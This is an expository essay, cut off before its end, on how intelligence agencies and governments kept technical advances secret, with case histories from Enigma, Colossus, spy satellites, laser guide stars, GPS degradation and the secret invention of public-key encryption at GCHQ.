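# How governments have kept technical advances secret for intelligence use, and what the record suggests about advanced AI

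## Why states keep technical advances secret

States gather signals intelligence by intercepting communications and other signals and, where needed, decrypting them. The best-documented signals intelligence agencies, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), break foreign codes and protect their own countries' communications. These agencies and their wartime predecessors have repeatedly discovered, obtained or learned of technical advances before the public did, kept them secret, and used them. The advances include codebreaking machines, new kinds of encryption, flaws in common software and, most recently, AI models that governments test or use before their general release. A government can keep an advance secret by classifying it, by asking or ordering others not to disclose it, or by requiring secrecy in a contract.

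### An advantage the target can cancel

Most technical advantages survive discovery. A country that learns of a rival's faster aircraft still needs years to build an answer to it. The ability to read a rival's messages is more fragile, because the target can often end it at little expense by changing the codebook or buying a different machine. A navy that merely suspects its cipher has been broken will replace it, even without knowing how it was broken, so a state that wants to keep reading the messages has to hide its success as well as its technique.

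James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, explained in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* how far cryptography departs from ordinary science. Most scientists try to publish first because their work gains its value by spreading, whereas cryptography is most valuable when possible adversaries know least about it. Professional cryptographers therefore work in closed communities, which are large enough for members to check one another's results but keep the work secret from outsiders.

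Britain and the United States turned the same reasoning into rules just after the Second World War. Under their *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), a wartime commander could act on an intercepted message, but a passing tactical gain was generally not reason enough to risk the source. Where practicable, the commander also had to give the enemy another explanation for the action first. A search aircraft might fly over a convoy before an attack so that the crew would blame the aircraft. In peacetime, protecting the source took priority over using it. The duty of silence had no end date. Even if the press printed the secret, insiders had to say nothing until they received unmistakable official notice. The NSA declassified these rules in 2010.

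However, a secret capability does not deter an adversary who does not know it exists. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long describe a trade-off between revealing a secret military capability for political advantage and hiding it so that it still works in a war. They find that states are more willing to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary may have no good countermeasure. Codebreaking usually does not meet the second condition, because an adversary can switch to a new cipher fairly easily. This helps explain why agencies guard codebreaking so closely.

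Some intelligence advantages survive exposure. Ben Buchanan, in *Nobody But Us* (2017), points to the United States' access to important internet cables and the NSA's combination of mathematicians and supercomputers, which adversaries may know a good deal about and still struggle to match or thwart. Other advantages fade slowly, because even if a software maker fixes a flaw on the day it learns of it, targets who neglect their updates stay exposed. Max Smeets, in *A Matter of Time*, argues that cyberweapons' power to do harm is temporary in a way that differs from other weapons in both degree and kind, and that how long they remain useful depends partly on the type of weakness they exploit.

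### Ciphers, keys and signatures

A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only the intended recipient can unscramble it. WhatsApp uses one to scramble each message before it leaves the phone.

The key is the secret value, in practice a long number, that determines how the cipher scrambles a particular message. Modern designers assume the enemy knows the cipher and rely only on the key staying secret. On a home Wi-Fi network, for example, the router and the laptop use the password to derive their keys, so a neighbour who owns the same router but lacks the password cannot read the traffic.

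Brute-force search means trying every possible key until one works. A bank card's four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, which is why a cash machine blocks the card after a few wrong guesses. Each extra binary digit, or bit, in a key doubles the work. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second would try all 2^56 keys of a 56-bit cipher in about 20 hours, but would take about 10^19 years to do the same for a 128-bit cipher. Codebreakers therefore look for shortcuts, many of which go around the cipher. Buchanan cites the cryptographer Adi Shamir's maxim that attackers usually bypass cryptography rather than break it.

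With an ordinary cipher, sender and recipient must share a key beforehand. Ellis recalled that in the 1960s the armed forces had to manage vast quantities of secret key material. Public-key encryption, which GCHQ's staff invented in secret before academics found it independently, removes this need. The recipient makes a pair of keys, publishes the one that locks a message and keeps private the one that unlocks it. Web browsers have long used public-key methods to connect privately to shops they have never contacted before, so that customers can safely type in card numbers. The protection relies on mathematical operations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, for example, but recovering the primes from the product can be beyond any ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so the US National Institute of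 Standards and Technology (NIST) has released three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer mathematical methods meant to resist such a machine.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a message digest. Route Fifty's *Guidelines released for secure use of digital signatures, hashing* (2009) listed approved US algorithms with digests of between 160 and 512 bits. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly work back from the digest to the file or find two files with the same digest. A well-run website stores digests of its users' passwords, so a thief who copies the database does not get the passwords themselves.

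A digital signature also uses a pair of keys, with the roles reversed. The signer applies the private key to the digest of a document, and anyone can then use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. Phones check the maker's signature this way before they install an update. Someone who could forge the signature could pass off hostile code as the update, so a secret weakness in signatures is at least as useful to an attacker as a secret way to read messages. NIST's *Guideline for Using Cryptographic Standards in the Federal Government* (2020) accordingly covers data integrity and the sender's identity as well as confidentiality.

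### Attack and defence in one agency

In the Second World War, German forces used a cipher machine called Enigma and American forces used one called SIGABA. Both were electromechanical rotor machines. The Allies broke Enigma, and they kept SIGABA safe by sending it only where American troops could guard it, with orders to destroy the machines before an enemy could take them. Buchanan uses the pair to show how little breaking an enemy's codes once interfered with protecting one's own. Reading Enigma did not expose SIGABA, because the two sides used different equipment.

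Governments and their adversaries now largely use the same technology. Governments all over the world run the same operating systems, and terrorists carry the same phones as everyone else. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in Windows that Microsoft does not know about. Such a flaw is called a zero-day because the maker has had no days to fix it. The NSA then faces an equities decision, the choice between keeping the flaw secret and telling Microsoft. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can break into a foreign army's computers, but a large part of the US government uses Windows too, and another country's hackers may find the same flaw, which specialists call independent rediscovery. If it tells Microsoft, everyone who installs the fix is safer, but the agency loses most of its access.

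The President's Review Group, a panel that Barack Obama set up in August 2013 after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked a mass of the agency's documents, explained why the conflict between exploiting a weakness and repairing it has grown. When the military ran its own separate systems, the panel reasoned, it could learn of a weakness, secretly order its own people to repair it, and go on exploiting the same weakness in the enemy's systems. Civilian networks have no such chain of command. A fix has to reach many owners, and it usually cannot do so without also alerting adversaries, so an agency that wants to keep exploiting a weakness has to leave the public exposed to it. The military now faces the same problem because it buys much of its hardware and software off the shelf.

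The panel also worried that agency staff who had found a way into a system might resist a patch that would lock them out. It saw a further incentive to favour offence, since a successful intrusion produces intelligence that senior managers see, while steady defensive work offers few dramatic successes. The panel therefore advised moving the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency. It accepted the main counterargument, that people learn to defend systems by breaking into them, but thought offensive and defensive staff could cooperate from separate agencies.

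The NSA did the opposite of what the President's Review Group had recommended. In 2016 it decided to merge the operational parts of its attacking and defending directorates, according to emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016). The defensive side had about 3,000 people and the collection side about eight times as many, and some of the defenders' advocates feared that industry would stop trusting them. Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought the line between the two jobs had almost disappeared, because a flaw that needs patching at home can often be used to collect intelligence abroad. He defended this overlap, which had alarmed the panel. The NSA's *Mission Is Just The Beginning* now lists combined defence and offence operations among the things its cybersecurity mission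 provides.

Britain also makes one agency, GCHQ, responsible for both intelligence gathering and cyber defence. In 2018 GCHQ and its defensive branch, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), publicly stated that they do not disclose every flaw they find and "retain" some for reasons of national security. According to *The Equities Process*, from IPCO, the office that oversees Britain's investigatory powers, the test is whether keeping the flaw brings a clear and overriding national security benefit.

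American officials long handled the dilemma with a rule of thumb called "nobody but us", or NOBUS. Under this rule, the NSA blocks the kinds of attack that others could carry out and keeps those that only it can. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that takes "four acres" of supercomputers to exploit. In his view, the NSA has no legal or ethical duty to get such a weakness fixed. The rule is hard to apply because the NSA has to judge what foreign services can do, and those services hide their abilities for the same reasons the NSA does. Buchanan thought the approach had worked well for a while, but by 2017 saw it coming to an end as adversaries grew more skilled and companies switched on strong encryption by default.

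### Six ways of holding back

Governments have held technical advances back in six main ways.

1. An agency conceals a discovery. Its own staff find something new and report it only to colleagues with clearance. Classification keeps it there.
2. An agency conceals that it has broken a code. The method may be familiar in outline, and the secret is that it has succeeded against a particular machine or cipher. Cover stories of the kind the 1946 regulations required belong here.
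3. A government restrains outside researchers. A professor or a company has made the discovery, and officials try to stop its publication by request, by conditions on funding or by law. One legal tool is the secrecy order, which forbids an American inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application.
4. An agency weakens products that others buy. It arranges for a machine, program or standard to contain a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that lets in whoever knows of it. The buyers believe that they have bought protection.
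5. An agency keeps software flaws. Here the maker has made an honest mistake, and the agency finds or buys knowledge of it and says nothing.
6. A government takes early access while the public waits. It uses or tests a frontier model, meaning an AI model among the most capable in existence, before general release. The public may know that the model exists and still be unable to use it.

How well a government can keep a technical advance secret depends a good deal on who knows about it and who can examine it. When a discovery is made in the government's own laboratories, nearly everyone who knows of it is a government employee or has a security clearance. A university researcher can publish against the government's wishes, and a company with a new model wants to sell it to customers. Backdoors and software flaws are also hard to keep secret because anyone can buy the products that contain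 them, take them apart and may find them.

### How long secrets last, and which ones come to light

Two periods matter in judging such a secret: the lead time, from the secret discovery until anyone openly publishes the same thing, and the secrecy period, from the discovery until the holder admits to it. For public-key encryption, the lead time was about six years, from an internal report of January 1970 to an American paper of 1976, while the secrecy period lasted until the late 1990s.

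Lead time is the better measure of how far ahead an agency was, because anyone can use an idea once it is openly published. The secrecy period reflects official habit more than technical advantage. American agencies must declassify documents after 25 years unless an exception applies, and they need a stronger case to keep them secret beyond 50 years, according to Peter Swire, a member of the President's Review Group, in Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*. Swire argued in 2015 that many secrets would no longer last that long, because the internet lets a leaker publish without a newspaper, agencies depend on technicians, many of whom dislike secrecy, and breaking into a computer leaves traces that listening to a radio does not.

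Historians can study only secrets that have ended, and these are not a random sample. Ellis wrote that the authorities normally release a cryptographic secret only once they are satisfied that keeping it brings no further benefit. Official releases therefore lean towards advances that are no longer useful, and most of the other known cases come from leaks and independent rediscovery. Because secrets that are still being kept are missing from the record, the average time that known secrets lasted is probably shorter than the true average.

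The record also tends to exaggerate agencies' leads. An agency has little reason to announce a discovery that outsiders matched within months, or one that it missed altogether, while people remember the striking leads. Ellis was unusually frank in noting that nobody in the closed community had anticipated one early family of public-key schemes, which academics published in the 1970s and which later proved weak.

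Software flaws offer a partial way around the problem. The debate over whether governments should keep zero-days secret or disclose them led the research organisation RAND (2017) to examine more than 200 of them, some still secret at the time. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* (2017) called it the first public research of its kind and reported an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure. Given that figure, RAND's researchers thought disclosing a flaw may protect the public only modestly. Even this study depended on someone who held undisclosed flaws and was willing to show them to researchers.

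The way secrets end has also changed. Governments largely disclosed their wartime codebreaking by choice, a generation or more later. But much of what the public knows about the NSA's work after 2000 comes from the documents Snowden leaked in 2013, which cut many secrets short at once. The short secrecy periods of recent years may reflect that one leak more than a general decline in governments' ability to keep secrets.

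## 1939 to 2000: codebreaking machines, spy satellites and telescope optics

### Enigma and the bombe

Poland at first kept the breaking of Enigma secret from its allies, and Britain later kept it secret from the public. Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish General Staff's Cipher Bureau, worked out the wiring of the German military machine in late 1932 without having seen one. He and two colleagues read German messages for nearly seven years, but their government did not tell London or Paris how. In July 1939, with German forces massing on the border, the Poles shared what they knew. *What's the context?* (2019), by the British government's historians, estimates that this shortened the British attack on Enigma by at least a year. It also records that Dilly Knox, Britain's leading Enigma codebreaker, was furious to learn that he had considered the right solution and rejected it.

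When an Enigma operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped some letters in pairs, then through three rotors with scrambled wiring. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors and the plugboard to light a lamp under the enciphered letter. At least one rotor turned with every keystroke, so the scrambling changed each time. The key was the choice of rotors, their starting positions and the plugboard connections. With three rotors chosen from a set of five, and with ten plugboard cables, there were about 1.6 × 10^20 possible keys.

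The bombe, an electromechanical machine that Alan Turing designed in 1939 and Gordon Welchman improved in 1940, avoided most of that search by starting from a "crib", a stretch of German that a message probably contained, such as the opening of a weather report. Enigma's reflector prevented it from ever enciphering a letter as itself, so the codebreakers slid the crib along the intercepted text and ruled out every alignment in which the same letter appeared at the same position in both. They then used a remaining alignment to draw a "menu", a diagram showing which letters the machine had turned into which others, and at which positions.

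The menu made it possible to test the rotors without knowing the plugboard. Suppose A became E at one point in the crib, E became T at another, and T became A at a third. For a given rotor position, assume the plugboard swaps A with K. The rotor wiring then determines E's partner on the plugboard, E's partner determines T's, and T's determines A's again. If A's partner is now anything other than K, the assumption was false. The bombe made all these deductions at once with electric current. If every possible partner for A led to a contradiction, it moved on to the next of the 17,576 rotor positions. Otherwise it stopped so that people could check the result by hand. Welchman's improvement used the fact that plugboard swaps work in both directions to produce contradictions sooner.

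The British gave the resulting intelligence the codename Ultra and told very few people where it came from. Early in the war, officials passed decrypts off as reports from a spy called Boniface, so many of the commanders who acted on them did not know about the codebreaking. In the Mediterranean, the crews of search aircraft provided cover by "discovering" supply convoys whose routes the decrypts had revealed, a method the 1946 regulations later recommended.

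The knowledge also helped Britain protect its own communications. According to RUSI's *Poland's Decisive Role in Cracking Enigma and Transforming the UK's SIGINT Operations*, by June 1940 the Germans could read every British military encryption system except Typex, a machine the Air Ministry had based on Enigma. The mathematicians attacking Enigma then advised on how to use Typex safely.

### Colossus and the Lorenz cipher

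The German High Command encrypted its most important messages with another machine, the Lorenz SZ, which attached to a teleprinter. A teleprinter represents each character as five on-or-off signals. The Lorenz machine used twelve wheels to produce a stream of random-looking characters, which it added to the message signal by signal. The result was "on" if the two signals differed and "off" otherwise. A receiving machine with the same wheel settings added the same stream again, which cancelled the first addition and left the original message.

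The British worked out the design of this machine without seeing one. In August 1941 a German operator sent a long message twice on the same settings, with small changes to the wording. When the codebreakers added the two intercepts together, the key stream cancelled out. John Tiltman separated the two texts that remained, which gave him about 3,700 characters of the key stream. By January 1942 Bill Tutte and his colleagues had deduced the machine's design from those characters. Five wheels, called chi, turned with every character. Five more, called psi, turned irregularly, and the last two controlled when the psi wheels turned.

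Each message still had its own starting positions, and in November 1942 Tutte found a way to recover them by counting. He looked only at whether each of a letter's five signals differed from the same signal in the previous letter. German text contains many doubled letters, and the psi wheels often stood still, so signals stayed the same more often than they would by chance. If the codebreakers removed the correct chi pattern from the first two signals, the remaining changes in those two signals matched about 55% of the time, compared with about half the time for a wrong pattern. The first two chi wheels had 41 and 31 positions, giving 1,271 combinations to try, each requiring a count over thousands of characters.

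Nobody could do that by hand fast enough to be useful. The first machine for the job, Heath Robinson, compared two loops of punched tape but had trouble keeping them in step at speed. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office, built Colossus, which replaced one tape with valves that generated the wheel patterns and read the message from the other at 5,000 characters a second. The first Colossus had 1,600 valves, and its successors had about 2,400. It did its first real job in February 1944, and ten were running by the end of the war in Europe. Operators programmed the machines with switches and plugs because they could not store a program.

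After the war Britain dismantled most of the Colossus machines, and Flowers burned his papers on orders. GCHQ kept two machines until about 1960. The US Army showed its electronic computer, ENIAC, to the press in February 1946, and for almost thirty years histories of computing began with ENIAC. The first real information about Colossus came out in the 1970s, and GCHQ released its full wartime report on the Lorenz attack only in 2000. Colossus was therefore about two years ahead of public technology, if ENIAC counts as its public equivalent, and it stayed secret for about thirty years.

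Flowers and his colleagues clearly lost credit because of the secrecy. It is harder to show that secrecy delayed computing, because the people who knew about Colossus took their experience elsewhere. Max Newman, who had run the section that used it, founded the computing laboratory in Manchester where the first stored-program computer ran in 1948. Harry Fensom, one of Flowers's engineers, later drew on Colossus engineering to design ERNIE, the machine that drew winning numbers for Britain's Premium Bonds. But they could not cite ten working machines as proof that thousands of valves would run reliably together, which sceptics of electronic computing doubted.

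### Thirty years of silence and the story of the resold Enigmas

Britain had learned well before the war that revealing decrypted messages could lead an adversary to change its codes. In 1927 ministers read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviets then switched to one-time pads, which nobody can break if their users follow the rules. After 1945 the British government stayed silent about Enigma, but a Polish historian described his country's success against it in 1967 and a French intelligence officer published his account in 1973. Official secrecy effectively ended in 1974 with *The Ultra Secret* by Frederick Winterbotham, who had organised the distribution of Ultra to commanders.

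A more cynical explanation for the silence has circulated ever since. An unsigned blog post, *Postwar disclosures* (2009), traces it to the historian David Kahn's New York Times review of Winterbotham's book. Kahn wrote that Britain had collected as many Enigmas as possible and resold them to developing countries, expecting to go on reading whatever those countries sent.

Several books say that Britain sold Enigma machines to third world countries in order to read their messages. Klaus Schmeh looked for evidence of this in *Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?* and found very little. He knew of no book that named the countries, the models or the dates, and machines from Africa, the Middle East or South America almost never turn up in museums or at auction. When he and the Enigma specialist Mark Baldwin asked an audience full of experts, the audience knew of only two cases: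 30 machines that ended up in Israel, and one machine from Argentina in an American collection. Neither case establishes that Britain sold the machines in order to read their owners' messages.

Schmeh also wondered how Britain could have read such traffic if, as the usual account has it, Churchill ordered the bombes destroyed. That objection is weaker, because the United States certainly kept some. Station HYPO's *The Last Days of the Enigma* (2025) reprints an article by William Kvetkas of the NSA's history centre about the last Enigma network the Americans read, which belonged to the East German police in Berlin. The Americans read it until 1955 or 1956, still running menus on a bombe. The traffic dealt with fire damage and minor arrests, and the staff could not see why their superiors gave the messages such high priority. Kvetkas guesses that the police might have mentioned the tunnel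 from which American and British intelligence were then tapping cables under East Berlin.

It is well established that Western codebreakers read other states' Enigma traffic after the war, and that governments' silence left users of such machines unwarned. The claim that Britain deliberately supplied the machines rests on Kahn's assertion and others' repetition of it. The separate sale of rigged cipher machines, which began in the 1950s, is far better documented.

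### Satellites that the other side knew about

Ultra would have been worthless if Germany had learned of it. American reconnaissance satellites were a different sort of secret, since the Soviet government knew they were overhead and flew its own from 1962.

The first of them, CORONA, took pictures from 1960 to 1972. Early publicity described its launches as a scientific programme named Discoverer. Television from orbit was too crude for spying, so the satellites carried film. A camera exposed the film over Soviet territory, and rollers wound it into a capsule. The capsule dropped out of orbit and opened a parachute over the Pacific, where an aircraft caught it with a trailing hook. The first twelve attempts brought nothing back. The thirteenth returned a capsule on 12 August 1960, and the next launch, six days later, took the first pictures. A typical frame covered about 10 by 120 miles,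 according to the CIA's *Corona Declassified*. The early cameras could pick out objects about 12 metres across, and the later ones about 2 metres.

Satellite film could take days or weeks to reach an analyst's desk. In December 1976 the United States launched the first KH-11, which turned images into electrical signals and sent them to the ground through a relay satellite. Analysts could now see a site on the day the satellite passed over it. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former CIA clerk, sold the satellite's manual to a Soviet intelligence officer for $3,000, giving Moscow a technical description of the KH-11 that the American public did not have.

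Washington had reasons to keep quiet even about what Moscow already knew. Public boasting might have pushed the Soviets to protest against the flights or try to stop them, and an adversary that knew exactly how sharp the pictures were could work out what it needed to hide. The government lifted the secrecy gradually. The arms control agreements of 1972 referred to satellites as "national technical means of verification", and President Carter acknowledged photographic reconnaissance in 1978. The government did not officially acknowledge the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which had run the satellites since 1961, until September 1992, although newspapers had named it in the 1970s.

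The pictures were released last. CIA's *Corona Declassification 1996* describes how Vice President Al Gore, who had championed environmental research as a senator, took CORONA out of a slow general review of old secrets and pushed for a separate order for it. President Clinton signed *Executive Order 12951* on 22 February 1995. It gave the agencies 18 months to hand over the images from CORONA and two smaller programmes, about 800,000 photographs on more than two million feet of film.

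By then the images were between 23 and 35 years old, and their age was part of their value. Gore pointed out that they recorded the Earth's surface at least a decade before any civilian satellite began to do so. Archaeologists have used them to trace ancient roads and settlements that ploughs and reservoirs have since destroyed. Secrecy delayed that research but didn't ruin it, because the film remained usable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* notes that some of the main participants in the programme had died before anyone could tell the story.

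### An artificial star

The military's work on telescope optics is the clearest early case in which outsiders unknowingly repeated secret research.

Stars twinkle because air at different temperatures bends light by different amounts. Light from a star reaches the top of the atmosphere as a flat wavefront, but parts of it fall behind others on the way to the ground, in a pattern that changes within milliseconds. As Laird Thompson explained in *Adaptive Optics in Astronomy*, a telescope with a 10-metre mirror therefore typically shows no finer detail than one with a 25-centimetre mirror. The astronomer Horace Babcock proposed a remedy in 1953, and Vladimir Linnik described the same idea in a Soviet journal in 1957. A sensor would measure the distortion in the light of a bright star, and a flexible optical surface would take on the opposite shape fast enough to cancel it, but nobody could build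 such a system in the 1950s. Today the flexible surface is usually a thin mirror with small pistons pushing and pulling on its back.

The US military built the first working adaptive optics system more than twenty years later, in Hawaii, and used it to photograph Soviet satellites. It operated mostly at twilight, when satellites were still sunlit and could serve as their own reference light. Astronomers studying a faint galaxy needed a bright star very close to it in the sky as a reference, and in visible light more than 99% of the sky has no suitable star.

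In 1981 Julius Feinleib, of Adaptive Optics Associates, suggested in a classified proposal that the military create an artificial star. Graham P. Collins (1992) explained the method in *Making Stars to See Stars*. A laser shines up through the telescope, air molecules a few kilometres up scatter some of the light back, and the sensor treats the glowing patch as a star. Because this artificial star is so close, its light comes down in a cone and misses some of the air that a real star's light passes through. The resulting error grows as the telescope's diameter to the power 5/3, so a low artificial star works poorly for a large telescope. Raising it from 10 to 20 kilometres reduces this error but takes 16 times the laser power.

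The physicist William Happer found a way round this in a 1982 report for Jason, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence. Meteors leave a thin layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometres up. A laser tuned to the yellow light that sodium absorbs makes the layer glow more than 10,000 times as brightly as ordinary scattering would at that height. Neither kind of beacon can show whether the whole image has shifted, because the air deflects the laser by the same amount on the way up as on the way down. The telescope still needs a faint natural star for that.

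The military wanted to hit satellites with lasers from the ground, as well as take sharp pictures. Humphreys, Bradley and Herrmann describe the problem in *Sodium-layer Synthetic Beacons for Adaptive Optics*. The satellite moves while the light travels, so the beam has to lead it by an angle of about 2v/c, where v is the satellite's speed and c the speed of light. For satellites near overhead, this angle is between 30 and 50 millionths of a radian, which is often large enough that the beam passes through different turbulence from the satellite's own light. An artificial star can be placed exactly where the beam is going. The Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, helped to pay for the research from 1983.

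In 1983 Robert Fugate's group at an Air Force laboratory in New Mexico tested the idea by pointing a laser almost exactly at Polaris. The artificial star and the real one gave nearly the same measurements of the distortion. In August 1988 researchers from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory corrected images with a mirror on 241 pistons. They raised the peak brightness of a star's image to 46% of its theoretical maximum, about ten times what it was without correction. Fugate's group achieved continuous correction in February 1989.

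Two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, had published the same idea in 1985 without knowing about the classified work. Thompson, who had set out to test the French proposal with Chester Gardner at the University of Illinois, put the military's lead at about four years. In January 1987 Thompson and Gardner produced a sodium beacon on Mauna Kea in Hawaii, but it was too blurred to use for measurements. Their funding then lapsed for two years. Thompson was working towards his first measurements with a low-altitude beacon when the Air Force revealed that it had made such measurements eight years earlier.

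The release came at a meeting of the American Astronomical Society in Seattle on 27 May 1991. In *Revolutionary Imaging*, the Air Force historian Robert Duffner writes that nearly 400 people crowded into the room, where Fugate showed a double star without correction and then with it. Officials had been preparing the declassification for about a year. An official at the National Science Foundation had told the military researchers that astronomers were about to redo much of their work at public expense. The Cold War was also ending, and the missile defence organisation had cancelled its ground-based laser, which had been the main reason for the secrecy.

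Some of those at the 1982 Jason meeting already regretted that they could not pass Happer's idea on to astronomers. The idea alone might not have helped much, since several astronomers knew in the early 1980s that a military programme existed and still thought adaptive optics impractical at any price. The test results from 1983 onwards, which showed that the method worked, were probably the more valuable secret. Once those were public, the European Southern Observatory gave its own laser guide star project higher priority. Thompson thought the release let astronomers build such systems five to ten years earlier than they had expected.

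Even so, astronomers did not use a laser guide star on one of the world's largest telescopes, the 10-metre Keck II, until 2003, according to SpaceNews. Declassification saved them from rediscovering the method, but they still had to find the money and build suitable lasers.

### A public signal made worse on purpose

With the Global Positioning System (GPS) the American government tried something else. It gave everyone the technology and kept the best version for itself.

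A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals travel 30 metres in 100 billionths of a second, so even a tiny error in a satellite's clock makes the calculated position wrong. Selective Availability, which the military switched on in March 1990, introduced such errors deliberately. The satellites varied their clock signals and broadcast slightly false data about their orbits, following a coded pattern that only authorised receivers could remove. The government kept the code secret but did not hide the practice. The official *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points* put the horizontal error at about 100 metres. The error drifted over time, so users could not quickly average it out.

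Within six months the military turned the feature off for the Gulf War, because many American troops were carrying civilian receivers for lack of military ones. It went back on in July 1991. By then engineers had a way round it called differential GPS, in which a station at a precisely known spot compares its true position with the one GPS gives and broadcasts the correction. Receivers that picked up the correction were accurate to between 1 and 7 metres. The US Coast Guard ran one of these services, so a government agency was counteracting the military's feature.

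In 1996 Clinton announced that he intended to end Selective Availability within ten years, and it stopped on the night of 1 May 2000. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) explained that the military could now degrade the signal in one region without affecting the rest of the world, and said that GPS receivers would become ten times more accurate. A reference station in Kentucky recorded a somewhat smaller gain. According to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, 95% of its readings fell within 45.0 metres on the last day of degradation and within 6.3 metres two days later. Hikers and drivers, with poorer equipment, could expect accuracy of 10 to 20 metres. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) reported one rumoured motive, that Clinton was helping Gore's presidential campaign. In 2007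 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature.

### Limits on what satellite companies may sell

American licences for commercial imaging satellites have worked in a similar way, by limiting how sharp a picture the public may buy. Until 2014, each pixel had to cover at least half a metre of ground. DigitalGlobe had two satellites that could do better, and it had to blur their pictures before selling them. *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery* reports that the government lowered the limit to 0.25 metres that June. The government made the company wait until its next satellite, with a resolution of 0.31 metres, had been operating for six months before selling pictures at full sharpness.

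Foreign competition has driven much of the loosening. A US law ties the limit on detail in satellite images of Israel to what foreign companies sell. The Commerce Department changed the limit from 2.0 metres to 0.4 metres in 2020, after finding that foreign companies readily offered images that sharp, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel*.

In the same year the United States applied this reasoning to all its licences. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues them, sorts satellites by whether someone else already sells equivalent data, according to its *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q1 2024* (2024). Only a satellite with no equal anywhere, classed as Tier 3, faces special temporary restrictions. These normally expire after three years, and the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State must personally justify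 any extension. SpaceRef quotes the official rationale that new technology "is likely to spread to foreign operators" in time, so a restriction can only give the government a chance to prepare. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* reports that 39 such conditions lapsed in July 2023, while a few stayed at the Defense Secretary's request. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the regulator did not publish a detailed list of the conditions, so the public could not fully judge what had changed.

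The US government can also hold pictures back without changing a licence, as it did during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In March the satellite company Planet Labs delayed its new images of the region, first by four days and then by two weeks. It consulted experts inside and outside government but insisted that the decision was its own, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April, at the government's request, it withheld images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, going back to 9 March. Chelsea Gohd's *'It probably will start a precedent'* quotes Victoria Samson of the non-profit Secure World Foundation, who thought the measure would limit Americans' understanding of the war more than it would affect the fighting. Planet's pictures had helped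 to establish the damage from a strike on an Iranian school a month earlier.

In July Planet reopened access to its images of almost 800 sites in Iran, and analysts used them to confirm heavy damage to bases and missile facilities. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (2026), citing the BBC, also reported that the limits still covered most of the Middle East, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza. Companies were still restricting images of the region at the start of December, when NEWSru.co.il (2026) reported that the restrictions were in place because officials worried Iran was using commercial images to target American bases.

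## 1969 to 1998: cryptographic discoveries made in secret

Discoveries in cryptography can take far less time and money than spy satellites and laser beacons, which took years of work and large budgets. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a new recruit at GCHQ, found the first workable form of public-key encryption in about half an hour. Outsiders could do the same work without a laboratory, and in 1977 three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found nearly the same method and published it.

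### Ellis's three tables

In the late 1960s, British officers expected radios to become so cheap that every soldier would carry one, which would have made delivering secret keys unmanageable. *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999) reports that they asked James Ellis to look for a solution early in 1969.

Ellis, like everyone else, thought it obvious that two people could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret. He changed his mind when he came across a Bell Telephone report from October 1944 on protecting telephone calls. In its scheme, the listener adds random noise to the line, which drowns out the speaker's voice for anyone tapping it. He then subtracts the noise at his own end, since he knows what he added. The speaker needs no key. The scheme was impractical, but it worked because the recipient took part in scrambling the message, and nobody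 had considered that possibility for ordinary ciphers. Ellis was in bed one night when he wondered whether they could work the same way, and he recalled that the proof took only a few minutes.

In *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, Ellis (1970) used three enormous look-up tables to set out a proof that lets the eavesdropper have copies of all three.

1. The recipient picks a random number k and keeps it secret. He looks it up in the first table, which gives another number x, and sends x to the sender.
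2. The sender looks up x and the message p together in the second table, which gives a scrambled message z, and sends z back.
3. The recipient looks up k and z in the third table, whose entries are arranged so that the answer is always p.

The eavesdropper has seen x and z but not k. The first table makes it easy to find x from k, but finding k from x is like reading through a whole telephone directory to find the name that goes with a number. Searching the second table for the message is just as slow. For a message of 100 bits, or about 20 letters, either search could take 2^100 trials.

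Nobody could build such tables, because the second would need 2^200 entries, more than there are atoms in the Earth. Ellis claimed only that the method was not impossible. Every cipher machine is equivalent to some table, so if tables with these properties can exist without contradiction, a practical machine might exist too. His own attempts to find one had failed, though some had seemed "tantalisingly near to success".

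### Cocks's half-hour

GCHQ's experts agreed that Ellis was right but failed for three years to find a practical version. Cocks arrived in September 1973 from Cambridge, where he had specialised in number theory. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him of Ellis's "whacky idea" as a curiosity. Cocks did not know that anyone had struggled with the problem. He thought at once of multiplying prime numbers, because this is easy to do but hard to reverse.

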